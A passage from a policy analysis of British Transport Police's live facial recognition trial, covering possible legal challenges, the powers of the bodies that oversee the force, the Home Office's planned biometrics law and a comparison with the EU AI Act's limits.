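The Met's victory makes a challenge to the clarity of BTP's policy less likely to succeed. Like the Met, BTP limits LFR to defined situations, has written watchlist criteria and requires senior authority for each deployment. But BTP's policy is looser in places than the one the judges approved. It lets staff expect a suspect to be at a station merely because criminals travel by train. BTP's data protection policy requires an "intelligence case" for every image on the watchlist, while its main policy allows the inclusion of people even when BTP has no intelligence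 that they will be at the station. A judge reading the documents "fairly and as a whole", as the High Court did with the Met's, might forgive these contradictions, but BTP would be wiser to remove them.

A challenge on necessity and proportionality looks more promising, because Thompson and Carlo did not raise proportionality and BTP's results are poor. The Data Protection Act requires the scanning to be strictly necessary. A claimant could point out that more than half a million scans found nobody, while officers at the same deployments arrested 13 people without the cameras' help. Evidence about effectiveness, which the High Court excluded in April, would be relevant to such a claim.

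BTP could credibly reply that a court would ask what the force could reasonably have expected when it authorised a deployment, and that a pilot has to run for a while before anyone knows whether it works. That argument was strong in February but weaker by August, though the move to the Underground gave BTP something new to test. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the police on operational matters, and the ruling in Bridges that the effect on each person is minor would still help BTP. BTP would probably win, but each further deployment without a match would weaken its case.

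### Who can check BTP now?

Three public bodies have some responsibility for the trial, and their powers differ greatly.

| Body | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police Authority | Sets the force's budget and objectives, and can require reports from the chief constable | Cannot direct police operations |
| ICO, the data protection regulator | Can demand information, carry out audits, order a force to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to £17.5 million | Can act only on data protection |
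| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Advises, reviews how the surveillance camera code is working, and reports on it | Cannot fine a force or order it to stop |

The Authority is well placed to judge whether the trial was worthwhile. Its members include people with experience of the railway industry and of passengers' interests, and it could make the chief constable explain the empty result in public. It could also refuse to fund a permanent scheme. But it is not fully independent, because it is responsible for the force's success as well as for scrutinising it.

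The ICO is the only one of the three that can order BTP to stop scanning. The Data Protection Act also requires a force to consult the ICO in advance if its assessment shows a high risk, which in practice means a risk that remains high despite the force's safeguards. BTP lowered several risks from high to medium, which may have determined whether it had to consult the ICO before switching on the cameras. The ICO could reasonably ask to see BTP's reasoning for the lower ratings.

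The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Professor William Webster, oversees a code of practice made under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but a court can take a breach into account. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster said he had observed recent live facial recognition deployments and found that practice differed between forces. He wants the future oversight body to have powers of audit, inspection and compliance.

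A passenger can also complain to BTP or the ICO, or go to court. Claimants normally have to apply for judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the decision they are challenging. That is a short time for someone who may not know the cameras scanned her.

### From consultation to a bill

The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks. Its *Options assessment* set out the difficult questions, such as how serious a harm must be to justify interfering with people's privacy, and when the police may search images on other government databases. The second question could matter as much to passengers as the first, since those databases include passport photographs.

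In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) described the consultation as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" and called for a "meaningful regulatory regime". Campaigners wanted tighter limits. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June on the "minimum, necessary" protections. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, argued for banning most uses.

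The King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, included a Police Reform Bill with a framework for facial recognition and a single regulator. The government changed in the summer, as Ghazi (2026) notes in *What is Before Parliament?*, but the plan survived. The Home Office responded to the consultation on 4 November, about six months late. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026), the government committed to legislation covering the police and other public bodies, with an independent oversight body that would replace and expand several existing roles.

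On 17 November, Webster was looking forward to seeing the bill, which had not yet reached Parliament. No report of its introduction had appeared by early December. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into whether new police technologies, including LFR, are delivering the benefits forces expect. BTP's results would be useful evidence for that investigation.

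Even if Parliament passed a bill quickly, the rules would take longer, because the government plans to write the statutory code of practice in consultation with the new regulator, which Parliament first has to create. BTP planned to finish its trial in November 2026, so the new law can affect only an extension or a permanent scheme.

### What would the law change at a station?

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", with officers using the technology only when they believe "wanted people could be present in an area". Read literally, this test is as easy to meet as the "some possibility" test in BTP's own policy, so it would change very little. BTP's lists would be considerably shorter if officers needed a specific reason to expect each person on them to be in the area, but the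 government's announcement does not propose this.

The word "wanted" could matter more, because BTP can list people who are obeying every condition of a court order and would not normally be called wanted. Yet in the same announcement, the Home Office praises police for using facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival, of whom officers arrested seven for breaches. The government evidently wants these checks to continue, so it will need either a wider term in the law or a separate rule for people under restrictions.

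The announcement does not say which offences would be serious enough for a watchlist, or mention approval by a judge or anyone else outside the police. Unless Parliament or the code says otherwise, BTP could therefore keep looking for people wanted for category B offences, with its own superintendents authorising the deployments. In the November statement, Webster asks what the tests of necessity and proportionality will look like, and which safeguards will be in the Act rather than the code. Parliament can amend a bill line by line, but usually has much less control over a code.

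A national code would still limit BTP's freedom to write its own watchlist criteria. The regulator could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, although the Home Office expects this only in "extreme cases". The regulator's power would depend on regular inspections and enough staff to carry them out, and Webster has asked whether it will have the resources.

The government also wants rigorous independent testing for bias. It says the algorithm in the LFR vans it funds has already been independently tested, but BTP uses masts and has not made clear whether its version of NeoFace is the same. A good rule would require tests of the exact version and threshold each force uses, repeated after any major update.

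The framework would apply to law enforcement in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). That includes every Underground station, but BTP also polices the railways in Scotland, so it may have to work under two sets of rules if it uses LFR there.

The European Union's AI Act sets much firmer limits, though it does not bind the UK. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass a law permitting such use, and a judge or independent authority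 must normally approve it in advance. Under these rules, BTP could probably look for a man suspected of rape or armed robbery, but not for a bicycle thief or someone who was obeying a court order. It could also look for missing people, whom it leaves off its watchlist. It would normally need outside approval for a search, rather than the approval of one of its own superintendents.
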